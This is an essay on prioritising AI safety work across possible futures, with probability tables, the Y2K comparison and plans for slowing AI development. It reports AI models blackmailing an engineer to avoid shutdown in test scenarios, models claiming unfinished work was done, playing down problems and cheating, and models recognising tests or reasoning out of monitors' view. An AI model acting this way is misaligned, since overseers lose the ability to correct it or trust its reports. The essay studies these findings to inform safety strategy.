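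| 98% | 8.8 | 17% |
| 95% | 21.4 | 33% |
| 90% | 40.5 | 48% |
| 85% | 57.4 | 57% |

The ranking of the easy and affectable futures reverses at about 91%. Optimists who drop a future from consideration because they expect it to turn out well are in effect choosing the top row, or something more extreme. The conclusion depends on whether the probability is 98% or 90%, and few people have evidence that could distinguish the two for an event that has never happened.

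The opposite mistake is to refuse to discount the future at all because a 2% risk of catastrophe seems far too high to ignore. The size of the risk is different from how much another year of work would reduce it. If the future does have a 98% chance of going well and the other assumptions hold, most of the next researcher's time should go elsewhere, however terrible the remaining 2% would be.

### Success at what?

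People can also mistake a high chance of solving alignment for a high chance that the future goes well. In Wentworth's fusion generator example, the AI system does what its user asked, conceals nothing and would have answered a question about bombs truthfully. The catastrophe comes from what people do with the design. Other aligned systems might help a small group seize power, or put people out of work faster than societies can adapt.

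A researcher who thinks alignment has a 98% chance of succeeding without extra help should multiply the remaining 2% by the harm from misalignment, and estimate the risks from misuse and concentration of power separately. The discount for default success then applies only to alignment research in that future, and some other kinds of work become more valuable there.

### The preparedness paradox

Successful precautions can make a danger look imaginary, because the disaster they prevent never happens. People call this the preparedness paradox, and the usual example is the Y2K problem. Many computer programs stored years as two digits and couldn't tell 2000 from 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures. Some people concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger, while others thought the repairs had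 worked.

The quiet New Year fits both explanations, so to choose between them we need cases where people prepared less. Italy and Russia prepared later and less thoroughly than the United States and Britain, and neither suffered a disaster. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, although both countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers elsewhere had already corrected. Systems with unrepaired faults did sometimes fail. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

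The faults were real, then, and the repairs prevented many failures, but the last billion dollars probably achieved much less than the first. Similarly, if safety teams make AI systems behave well, it would be a mistake to credit the nature of AI and close the teams. But the teams' importance does not show that doubling them is worthwhile. A discount for default success applies to additional effort, so someone can apply it and still insist that the existing work continue.

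AI researchers have an advantage over historians of Y2K because they can leave out a piece of safety training and see how the model behaves.

### The case for optimism in 2026

A recent Anthropic experiment of this kind is also a good example of trial and error on an alignment problem. In 2025 the company reported that models from across the industry sometimes did terrible things in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude's safety training had a gap, because it consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, while in the scenarios Claude acted as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. They think Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on the behaviour of AI characters in the text it had first learned from.

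That finding counts against the most relaxed optimism. The Cosmos Institute attributes models' good behaviour mainly to human writing, but in this case the bad example seems to have come from human writing too.

The researchers then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
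|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same material | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

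The examples of advice are the most encouraging. They used about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of scenarios resembling the tests, and they looked nothing like the tests themselves, since the person faced the dilemma and the AI only advised. They also produced the best overall result on a broader automated audit. One would hope to see this if a model had learned principles rather than the answers to a particular test. In related experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the principles and on stories about admirable AI systems, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. They also found that improvements of this kind survived later reinforcement learning.

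Trial and error may also become much easier. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers that searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. The automated researchers worked on ten faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with requests meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Their best methods reduced all ten significantly, largely preserved the models' general abilities and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. If automated researchers can repair known faults this well, a future in which every important fault becomes known looks promising.

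Informed observers also think well of current models. In the LessWrong post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, judges most large language models to be pretty well aligned. Hubinger would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical person, but still worries a great deal about future systems.

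Serious misbehaviour also seems to be rare. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. An earlier, narrower search had missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth, so whether a search finds an incident depends on which transcripts it covers. In all four, Claude had been assured it was in a simulation before an outside partner mistakenly connected it to the internet.

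### Where the evidence stops

In the same experiments, however, training directly on scenarios like the tests improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate audit. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Wentworth described a very similar failure in 2022.

Something similar happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After Anthropic trained it on artificial scenarios, its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved far more often than later models. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda says that the model scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment, but that researchers then realised it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. A score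 of zero can therefore mean either that a model is safe or that the test no longer works.

Good behaviour doesn't always carry over to new situations either. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads work at the company that produced the encouraging results on ethical advice, and wrote this seven months after them. The two accounts are compatible because the earlier results cover the best methods on a chosen set of tests, while Lindsey describes a general tendency. Together they suggest that good behaviour can transfer to new situations, but not yet reliably.

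Lindsey also reports that problems may be getting harder to see. Developers check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing its reasoning down than earlier Claude models could. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. This matters for the optimists' argument because trial and error starts with seeing what goes wrong. Anthropic's interpretability team is now focusing on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

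In everyday use, Greenblatt found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 misaligned in an ordinary sense. On long, difficult tasks they often stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems and sometimes cheated. Other AI systems that reviewed the work were surprisingly easy to convince. It seems to Greenblatt that models are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it well, though he doesn't think they are pursuing a hidden plan. This evidence comes mainly from one person, who deliberately pushes models to their limits on tasks that are hard to check.

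Greenblatt also makes a forecast that optimists can test, giving a 70% chance that, on tasks of similar relative difficulty, this behaviour becomes much less of a problem within a year and a 45% chance that it almost disappears. But Greenblatt thinks similar misalignment will very likely persist on tasks where even human experts disagree about what counts as good work. Much safety research is like this. If companies hand it over to AI systems, models could be least reliable on the work that most needs honest results.

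Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the current overall risk as "low". The company argues that its models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from many kinds of misalignment. The rating was "very low" in February, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised it because of the break-ins.

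Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

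Limited capability is the main protection people have from today's AI models, but AI companies are spending enormous sums to remove the limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from AI-driven research was low for the models of July 2026, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. Someone who expects a future with far more capable AI to go well therefore needs a reason other than limited capability.

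### Correcting the discount

An optimist who discounts a future because it should go well by default can make that discount much more reliable by stating what is supposed to cause the success, estimating the remaining risk, and naming an observation that would show the cause is failing.

| Supposed cause of success | What happens if other people stop working on it | What would show it failing |
|---|---|---|
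| Ordinary training produces good aims | It continues | Models without special safety training behave worse as they become more capable |
| Customers reject badly behaved products | It fails once nobody fixes the faults | Visible faults become rarer, but experts find as many as before in work that is hard to check |
| Staff, norms and policy keep companies careful | It fails | Companies release models that fall short of their own standards, or weaken the standards |
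| Safety training removes faults | It fails for new models | Models do well on the tests used in development and badly on tests kept apart from it |
| AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe | It lasts until capabilities grow | Models cross capability thresholds before safeguards improve |

Some of these signs had appeared by late 2026. Sonnet 4.5 did well on scenarios like those in its training and worse elsewhere, and METR thought a capability threshold might have fallen. Neither sign means that failure is likely in every future, but an optimist who relies on either cause should now lower their estimate of the chance that the future goes well without extra help.

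Naming the cause also makes the remaining risk easier to estimate, because judging how sure we are of the cause is easier than judging the chance of success directly. Suppose the cause is that safety training will work on much more capable models, and the chance of success is 99% if it does and 50% if it doesn't. A researcher who is 98% sure that it will work should give the future a 98% chance of success, and one who is 82% sure should give it about 90%.

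The researcher can then divide the easy future in two. With 82% confidence in the cause, the future's 45% probability splits into about 37% where the cause holds and 8% where it fails. By the same formula, the first part has a priority of 3.7 and the second 20.3. The total is 24, compared with 40.5 when the researcher uses a single chance of 90% for the whole future. About 85% of that 24 comes from the part where the cause fails. The objection to Wentworth's third step suggests that work might be only a third as effective there. If so, that part's priority falls to 6.8, still nearly twice the other part's.

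Even someone who expects success should usually aim any extra effort at the ways the expected cause of that success could fail. A person who relies on safety training, for example, could design tests that models can't recognise as tests, or check whether training on ethical advice still works on the largest models. But a donor can reasonably give little weight to developing one more method for reducing flattery on a public benchmark, because that project will probably go well anyway. Automated researchers already do this work well, success is easy to measure, and companies have strong reasons to pay for it.

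## Futures judged beyond help

### Four claims behind the word "hopeless"

People who call a future hopeless may mean that success is very unlikely, that no technical method could make advanced AI safe, that too little time remains to develop one, or that governments and companies lack the will to act. Each claim is a reason against a different kind of work.

| Claim | Work it argues against | What it leaves open |
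|---|---|---|
| The odds are very low | None in particular | Any action that multiplies the odds |
| No technical solution exists | Research on how to make advanced AI safe | Stopping or slowing development; gathering evidence and warning others |
| There is too little time | Research that takes many years to pay off | Buying time; quick measures; groundwork that AI researchers could finish |
| The political will is missing | Plans that need governments or companies to cooperate now | Changing minds; preparing for a crisis; methods a small team can use anyway |

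None of these claims alone shows that nothing would help, but some pairs nearly do. If no technical solution exists, the main remaining option is to stop or slow development, which takes political will. Someone who believes that both the solution and the will are missing has a much stronger case for hopelessness, but must defend both claims.

Very low odds are the weakest reason to give up on a future, but they make it hard to think clearly. Much of the debate about hopelessness is about this difficulty.

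### Dying with dignity

On April Fools' Day 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced that humanity was very unlikely to survive advanced AI, and that people working on the problem should help humanity "die with dignity". But he mostly meant it, and Ladish (2022), in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, reports hearing him make nearly all the same points on other days.

Yudkowsky measures dignity by how much an action raises the log-odds of humanity's survival. He chose this unit partly for morale, because few people can stay motivated by a gain that rounds to zero. Progress is easier to see in doublings of the odds, about 13 of which would raise the chance of survival from 0.01% to 50%. A commenter on Ladish's essay suggests the unit also has a practical advantage, since people may be able to tell which of two plans is more dignified even when both seem to leave the chance of survival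 at zero.

Measuring gains in log-odds can mislead someone who is unsure which future to expect. Suppose a researcher gives an 80% probability to a grim future with a 2% chance of success and a 20% probability to an open future with a 40% chance. The overall chance of success is 9.6%. A project that doubles the odds only in the grim future raises it to 11.1%, while one that doubles them only in the open future raises it to 13.0%. Yet averaging the log-odds gains across the two futures makes the project for the grim future look four times as good. Calculating the overall chance before converting it to log-odds avoids this error.

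### The price of convenient assumptions

Yudkowsky also warns against a tempting argument from low odds. Suppose someone has a scheme that works only if AI systems stay easy to monitor. They reason that everyone is doomed otherwise, so they plan as if the systems will. The scheme also turns out to need a company to share its models, so they assume that too. Yudkowsky thinks people who reason like this rarely keep count of their assumptions and are soon planning for a world that has almost no chance of being real. A commenter on Ladish's essay recalls Yudkowsky's view that one can get away with such an assumption about once.

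A scheme that depends on four independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true, has only a 6.25% chance of success. If a researcher's work raises one of those chances from 50% to 60%, the scheme's chance of success rises by 1.25 percentage points. A researcher who takes the other three assumptions for granted will count the gain as 10 points, eight times its actual size.

This doesn't make it wrong to work on one part of an unlikely plan. Ladish expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and thinks it legitimate to work on one of them even if the others will probably fail. The researcher in the example can do that, provided they use 1.25 points when comparing it with other work.

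*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* argues for plans that still work when some of their conditions fail, and for the same breadth within each part of a plan. Two independent copies of the four-step scheme have a 12% chance that at least one succeeds. A single scheme with two independent ways to succeed at each step has a 0.75⁴, or about 32%, chance. Both arrangements involve eight attempts, but in the first, one failed step ruins a whole copy.

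Real conditions are seldom independent. A frightening accident might make governments, companies and the public more cooperative at the same time, which would raise the chance that every condition holds above 6%.

### Playing to outs

Ladish accepts Yudkowsky's strategy but finds the slogan depressing, because it brings to mind a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. The alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. When a player is losing badly and playing safe would only delay defeat, they can work out which cards, known as outs, would still allow a win, and play as if one will turn up.

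The obvious objection is that a card player knows what is in the deck, whereas nobody has a list of the ways humanity might avoid an AI takeover. People who play to their outs can therefore only play to the ones they think of, and may ruin others they haven't noticed. Another commenter doubts that the approach works for a group, since a hundred people without shared leadership could easily undermine each other's efforts. Ladish concedes much of this. Ladish knew of no outs when the essay appeared, and recommended looking for them in alignment strategies that might work, unusually able researchers, and policies that would allow more time.

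A bad plan can also do damage in futures that were never hopeless, so "we're doomed anyway" is not a sufficient defence of a risky plan unless the speaker is sure of the doom. In the earlier four-future example, a drastic measure that multiplied the odds in the hopeless future by five would raise the chance of success there from 2% to about 9%, adding 1.1 percentage points to the overall chance. If the same measure lowered the easy future's chance from 98% to 95%, it would subtract 1.35 points from the overall chance and do more harm than good.

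### If no technical solution exists

*Core views on AI safety* (2023), published when Anthropic was a much smaller company, described how Anthropic's work would change in a future beyond help. It set out three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques such as RLHF are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable because people can't control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so nobody should build one.

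Anthropic expected safety research to matter most in the intermediate scenario and to be unlikely to "move the needle much" in the pessimistic one. This discount for hopelessness applies only to the search for working safety techniques. In the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic planned to collect as much evidence as possible that the techniques fail and to warn the world's institutions so that they could prevent the development of dangerous AI. If the situation were only nearly that bad, it thought the world might halt AI progress while researchers concentrated on safety.

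An experiment that shows a safety method failing would therefore be one of the most valuable results in this future. But it would be hard to interpret, because methods also fail when a problem is solvable and people haven't worked on it enough. Anthropic added that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and concluded that people should act as if they may be in a pessimistic scenario unless they have sufficient evidence otherwise.

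It is also unclear who would respond to the alarm. Anthropic sells the systems it would be warning about, and critics have since accused it of weakening its promise to stop on its own. In a pessimistic future, evidence would probably have to persuade governments as well as developers.

After years of technical research, MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, has changed its priorities in much this way. In a 2024 strategy update, it expected to give policy and communications a higher priority than research. Researchers have also drafted an international agreement to delay superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field) until people can develop it safely. They think a race would be worse than the agreement, though they accept that the agreement would give up some benefits of AI, end the United States' lead, create some risk of authoritarian abuse and perhaps leak secrets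 through inspections.

The drawbacks of a halt are greatest in futures where alignment would have succeeded without one. A first step with fewer drawbacks is to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development if the evidence turns out badly. It would have some value even to people who think alignment is solvable, since they too might want more time.

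### If there is too little time

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, he says alignment is probably solvable but people are not on course to solve it in time. His median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

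Kokotajlo thinks it is absurd to expect a company to solve the alignment problem by pausing for three months at the critical moment. A clever misaligned system may hide its faults, so developers can't rely on quick feedback. They may also have to change methods several times and repeat long training runs on the way to superintelligence, and safety measures take additional time. He doubts that people could solve the problem without AI help even in a decade, but he thinks they plausibly could in that time with a vast number of trustworthy AIs doing research.

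The claim therefore depends on how much time is left, and there are two ways to answer it. One is to gain more time. A commenter on *What's the short timeline plan?* argues that if AI suddenly alarmed governments, the United States and China might agree a treaty in a few weeks to a year. Such a treaty would need ways to check compliance, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander reports that suitable monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. Unless people start on it before the crisis, a fast treaty would have to begin with cruder methods, such as public declarations of chip purchases and mutual inspections.

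The other way is to leave work for AI to finish. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues for working on theories that would take people decades to make practical, even if AI arrives long before people could complete them. One example is agent foundations, the study of how goal-directed systems reason and decide. Future AI researchers will need direction, which an unfinished theory provides. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study.

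Three things have to go right for that to happen. The AI researchers must be honest enough to help, which is part of what alignment research aims for. Somebody must also choose to run them on this problem. Commenters disagree about who that would be. Some expect outsiders to buy access to nearly the best models, while others expect companies to keep most of their computing power for themselves. Finally, the unfinished work must help more than it misleads. If the chances of these are 50%, 40% and 50%, the research has 10% of the value it would have if it were sure to be picked up and useful. One critic of the essay similarly guesses that short timelines make such work about ten times less useful.

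Recent results support only part of the essay's hope. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested fixed faults that people could already measure, but theoretical research rarely has a score to optimize. A researcher who wants to leave something useful behind should therefore put considerable effort into stating the problem precisely and explaining how to check a proposed answer.

The essay's title is overstated, because short timelines do reduce the value of slow research. But that research still has some value, and someone with rare theoretical skills may have no better option.

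### Political will and Plans A to E

In Greenblatt's Plans A to E, less political will means less time for safety work, and the main task changes as well.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time gained for safety | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments together | About 10 years | Extensive safety research while AI advances slowly |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A focused safety effort |
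| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | A quick, possibly rough handover of work to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside a company | Very little | Get useful research out of AI and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Build political will |

In October 2025, Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. In 2026, Greenblatt put it at about 20% under Plan C and 45% under Plan D, for a later scenario that reuses the letters with slightly different definitions. At these risks, the slope of the logistic curve is about 0.07 for Plan A, 0.16 for C, 0.25 for D and 0.19 for E. If only the slope mattered, a year of technical work would achieve the most under Plan D and the second most under Plan E.

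Plan E is discounted because b, the measure of how strongly effort affects the odds, is low. A new safety technique does little good in a company where nobody will use it. Greenblatt recommends building political will there instead, and aims most effort at Plans C and D, where at least a few people inside a company would apply what researchers give them. He stresses the role of company staff and leaders, who can improve the work and also make the better plans more likely. By his figures, moving a company from Plan E to Plan D cuts the risk by 30 percentage points, more than moving it from Plan D to Plan C.

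A lack of political will is therefore compatible with a lot of useful work. It mainly affects which work is useful.

### A plan that its authors think unlikely

*AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, July 2026) recommends what governments should do about superintelligence, whereas the group's earlier *AI 2027* was a forecast. In the *AI 2040* scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a slowdown. The United States proposes one to China in 2029, China accepts, and both pause new training runs while each country's inspectors check the other's data centres. Research then resumes in the open. It pauses again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and people spend the next years on alignment before letting AI advance towards superintelligence in 2040.

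The authors compared this plan with several others, and *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives their figures. The chances of avoiding takeover are Eli Lifland's estimates. He is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. The last column gives the range across five of the authors.

| Plan in *AI 2040* | What happens | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
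|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree a verified slowdown | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation slows US companies by at least two months | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company gives up at least a month of its lead | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race, with at least 1% of resources on safety | 25% | 25–50% |

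80,000 Hours gives the chance of Plan A, or something like it, as 5–20%. Its advocates don't expect it to happen, but recommending it can still make sense. By Lifland's estimates, each percentage point of probability that moves from Plan D to Plan A adds 0.47 percentage points to the chance of avoiding takeover. That is about twelve times what one researcher-year added to the overall chance of success in the earlier invented example. It is hard to know whether a dozen people could raise the probability of a US–China treaty by one point in a year, but its low probability doesn't show that they couldn't.

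Kokotajlo and Greenblatt also disagree about how bad Plan D, the most likely plan, would be. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding takeover under it, and Greenblatt gives 55%. The slope of the curve is 0.09 at Kokotajlo's estimate and 0.25 at Greenblatt's, so Kokotajlo should discount the leverage by less than a factor of three relative to Greenblatt. Someone who gave 1% should discount it much more.

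### Objections to Plan A

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, collects dozens of responses. Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction was that "too many low probability things" had to go right, but on reflection he decided that the problem is very hard and that this may be the best plan anyone has. His first objection would be fair against a forecast but is weaker against a plan, which only needs to beat the alternatives and survive some of its own failures. Greenblatt thinks Plan A would survive partial failure well, because verification and openness would help even if governments carried out the rest badly.

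Other critics reject the scenario's account of the danger. The journalist Timothy Lee doubts that superintelligence would be anywhere near all-powerful. If he is right, there is little reason for a slowdown. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the danger is greater than the scenario describes. He expects people who use AI to help with alignment research to converge on wrong answers and keep going. He hopes Plan A would produce enough evidence of trouble to persuade governments to switch to a complete shutdown, which the scenario calls Plan S.

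The authors are sympathetic to Plan S but think it would probably break down within about a decade. Alexander points to arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a deal lasts only ten years, researchers need to make progress on alignment in that time, and the authors think they can do more with better AI systems to study and use. The choice between Plans A and S therefore depends on how long a treaty would hold and how hard alignment is, since faster research over ten years would help little if alignment needs fifty.

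A commenter in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* thinks Plan A leaves a large gap. If researchers remain free to publish, somebody may find a method so efficient that superintelligence can run on modest hardware, and then controlling giant data centres won't help. The commenter wants limits on what researchers may share, and openly defends this as planning for humanity's remaining chances, because governments may suddenly find the will to act and a plan that can save people should be ready if they do. A co-author replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if both governments knew of the efficient method, each could use it in secret.

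The politics of Plan A are the hardest part to believe. Companies would have to publish nearly all their AI research. *Total research transparency would be nice* favours the idea but admits that it means forcing some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable secrets and asking the United States to surrender much of its lead over China. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement suggests that a president who thought AI this dangerous might take over the companies instead, a possibility the scenario omits.

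### How political pessimism has aged

Some powerful people are at least listening to warnings about AI in 2026, four years after Yudkowsky wrote that in the end nobody would listen to the people who understood the danger. According to Hamamoto, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in late July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Kokotajlo estimated that leading companies use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and proposed cutting this to around 10%.

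The AI Futures Project has also become more flexible about which step comes first. *AI 2040* puts the international deal before serious domestic regulation, but in August the group suggested that the United States might regulate its own companies first. China learns a good deal from American models and methods, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. This removes a common reason for hopelessness, the belief that nobody can act until everyone agrees.

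An essay and a hearing are small steps compared with what Plan A requires, and all five authors who gave estimates still think Plan D is the most likely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they don't believe people can prevent superintelligence, only delay it. Anyone who put the chance of a strong international agreement at zero in 2022 was too confident, but an estimate of 5% or 10% today is in line with those of the people who wrote the plan.

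Political will can also change much faster than technology. Alexander quotes the economist Milton Friedman's view that real change happens in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready gets to shape the future. If people wait for political will before drafting a treaty or building inspection equipment, the crisis may end before they finish.

### Recalculating the hopeless future

In the earlier comparison of four futures, the hopeless one had a priority of 2.9 and the affectable one had 37.5. The table changes the two estimates a pessimist is most likely to get wrong.

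| Hopeless future | Priority |
|---|---|
| Original estimates | 2.9 |
| Chance of success is 10% instead of 2% | 13.5 |
| Chance is still 2%, but an action is five times as effective | 14.7 |
| Chance is 10% and an action is five times as effective | 67.5 |

A researcher who was far too pessimistic about the odds, or who overlooked a much better action, may still be right to work on the affectable future. The ranking reverses only if the researcher made both errors. The discount for hopelessness is therefore fairly robust in this example, unlike the discount for default success, which depended on the difference between 98% and 90%.

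The odds could be wrong because they come from a mistaken model of the problem. Suppose the researcher is 80% sure of the reasoning behind the 2% and thinks the chance would be 40% if that reasoning is wrong. The priority rises to 9.6, with about three quarters of it coming from the case where the reasoning is wrong. The researcher gives this more hopeful case only a 20% chance, so it isn't the kind of convenient assumption Yudkowsky warns against. Yudkowsky also expects more bad surprises than good ones, but a bad surprise can lower a 2% chance by at most two percentage points, while a good one can raise it by much more. If the original 2% already accounts for surprises, though, the researcher shouldn't count them again.

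The other correction is to look for different actions, which is more worthwhile for a whole field than for an individual. Suppose a year of searching has a 10% chance of finding something 20 times as effective as current work in the hopeless future. If the search succeeded, each later year spent on that work would have a priority of about 59, compared with 37.5 in the affectable future. Ignoring diminishing returns, the search is worth doing if about 18 researcher-years of work would follow a success. A funder with a hundred researchers should therefore pay someone to keep looking, although a researcher with only one year to give should not spend it on the hopeless future.

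## Futures where others are already acting

### Why the next unit of effort adds less

Crowding can make extra work a poor choice even when the outcome is still undecided and the work is effective. This is usually because people solve the easier problems first.

Suppose a field contains thirty problems of equal value. Ten of them take 1 researcher-year each, ten take 10 and ten take 100. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten problems take 10 researcher-years in total, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. At the start, one more researcher-year solves a whole problem. After 10 researcher-years, it solves a tenth of a problem, and after 110, a hundredth.

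Cotton-Barratt uses this kind of reasoning in *Areas of endeavour* to explain why each doubling of effort in a field often produces roughly the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt assumes that difficulty varies smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems aren't systematically more or less valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the others. Researchers needn't know in advance which problems are easy, because they solve the easy ones first even if they divide their time equally among all the unsolved ones.

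The leverage formula can exaggerate crowding when a field is running out of problems, because returns can then fall more slowly than the formula implies. One of Cotton-Barratt's models has a hundred equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort reduces the value of the next unit by a factor of only 1.4, whereas the formula, which divides by the effort x, implies a factor of 2. Cotton-Barratt doubts that fields often run out of problems, since research tends to raise new questions.

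Computer chips are a well-known example of diminishing returns. The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, but an OECD book chapter cites a finding by Bloom and colleagues that the research effort behind these doublings has grown nearly twentyfold. However, a participant in the discussion of *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* calculates that each researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors a year as in the early 1970s. Whether returns have diminished therefore depends on whether we count doublings or transistors. A safety team could likewise find more faults every year while reducing the risk of takeover by less and less, so anyone judging whether a field is crowded should measure its output by the chance of success.

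### Crowded, replaceable or safe

People often confuse crowding with replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if you didn't. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. If another surgeon would otherwise have taken the job, the first surgeon saved fewer than a hundred lives by taking it. This could happen even in a country with far too few surgeons, if the hospital can pay for only one. The surgeon is then replaceable, but surgery isn't crowded. Conversely, a mathematician may be the only person who would ever pursue an idea, but in a field so crowded that the idea adds little.

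80,000 Hours has apologised in an article for sometimes implying that a worker's direct impact is close to zero because of replaceability. The impact can be larger because an employer may be unable to hire anyone else, the best candidate may be much better than the next, and a candidate who misses out can do something useful elsewhere.

Suppose a safety team offers a job to a researcher who would do one unit of useful work a year. If she declines, there is a 75% chance that the team hires someone who would do 0.8 units. Her acceptance therefore adds an average of 0.4 units to the team's work. If the other candidate would otherwise do 0.4 units of safety work elsewhere, her acceptance adds another 0.3 units on average, bringing the total to 0.7. Replaceability thus changes how much work her decision adds. This effect is separate from crowding, which changes the value of each unit of work.

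A crowded field can also be likely to fail. Suppose 2,000 researchers are building tools that detect deception by reading what AI models write while they reason, but the most dangerous models will reason without writing anything down. The chance of success might be only 10%. By the leverage formula, another researcher-year in this field would add about a quarter as much as one in the hopeless future from the earlier comparison, which had a 2% chance of success but only 100 researcher-years of effort. A donor might be right not to fund another tool of the same kind, but would be wrong to stop worrying about deception because the field is crowded.

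### What companies do for their own reasons

Companies do much of the work on AI safety and would do it anyway. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises governments, foundations and other institutions that try to act in the public interest. It points out that alignment makes AI systems more useful as well as less dangerous, and that customers pay more for a system that does what they want. Public money for work that mainly makes products more useful may only replace money that companies would have spent.

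Guest and colleagues expect companies to neglect work on large-scale risks. A company that spends heavily on this work may fall behind its competitors. It can tell more easily that a product has become more useful than that a catastrophe has become less likely. It may also keep much of the profit from its systems while other people bear most of the harm from a disaster, though Guest and colleagues did not try to measure how far this is true.

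They therefore recommend supporting projects that reduce large-scale risks a lot relative to how much they increase usefulness. Their examples include preventing AI systems from seeking unnecessary power, detecting when a system behaves in a new way, and deliberately building models with dangerous faults to study them. A funder with a large budget will run out of the best projects and should then support those with a lower ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness.

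Neglect is a good sign only if others have bad reasons for it, since they may know something the newcomer doesn't. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* sets this out in a formula:

value of one more unit = (apparent importance and tractability + the part you can't see) ÷ resources already there

Suppose two problems look equally important and tractable to a donor, but the first receives 100 units of effort and the second 400. If funders chose those amounts arbitrarily, the next unit does four times as much good on the first problem. But if the other funders are well informed and share the donor's values, they will have moved money until the next unit did equal good on both. The second problem then gets four times as much effort because it really is four times as important or tractable, and the donor gains nothing by choosing the first.

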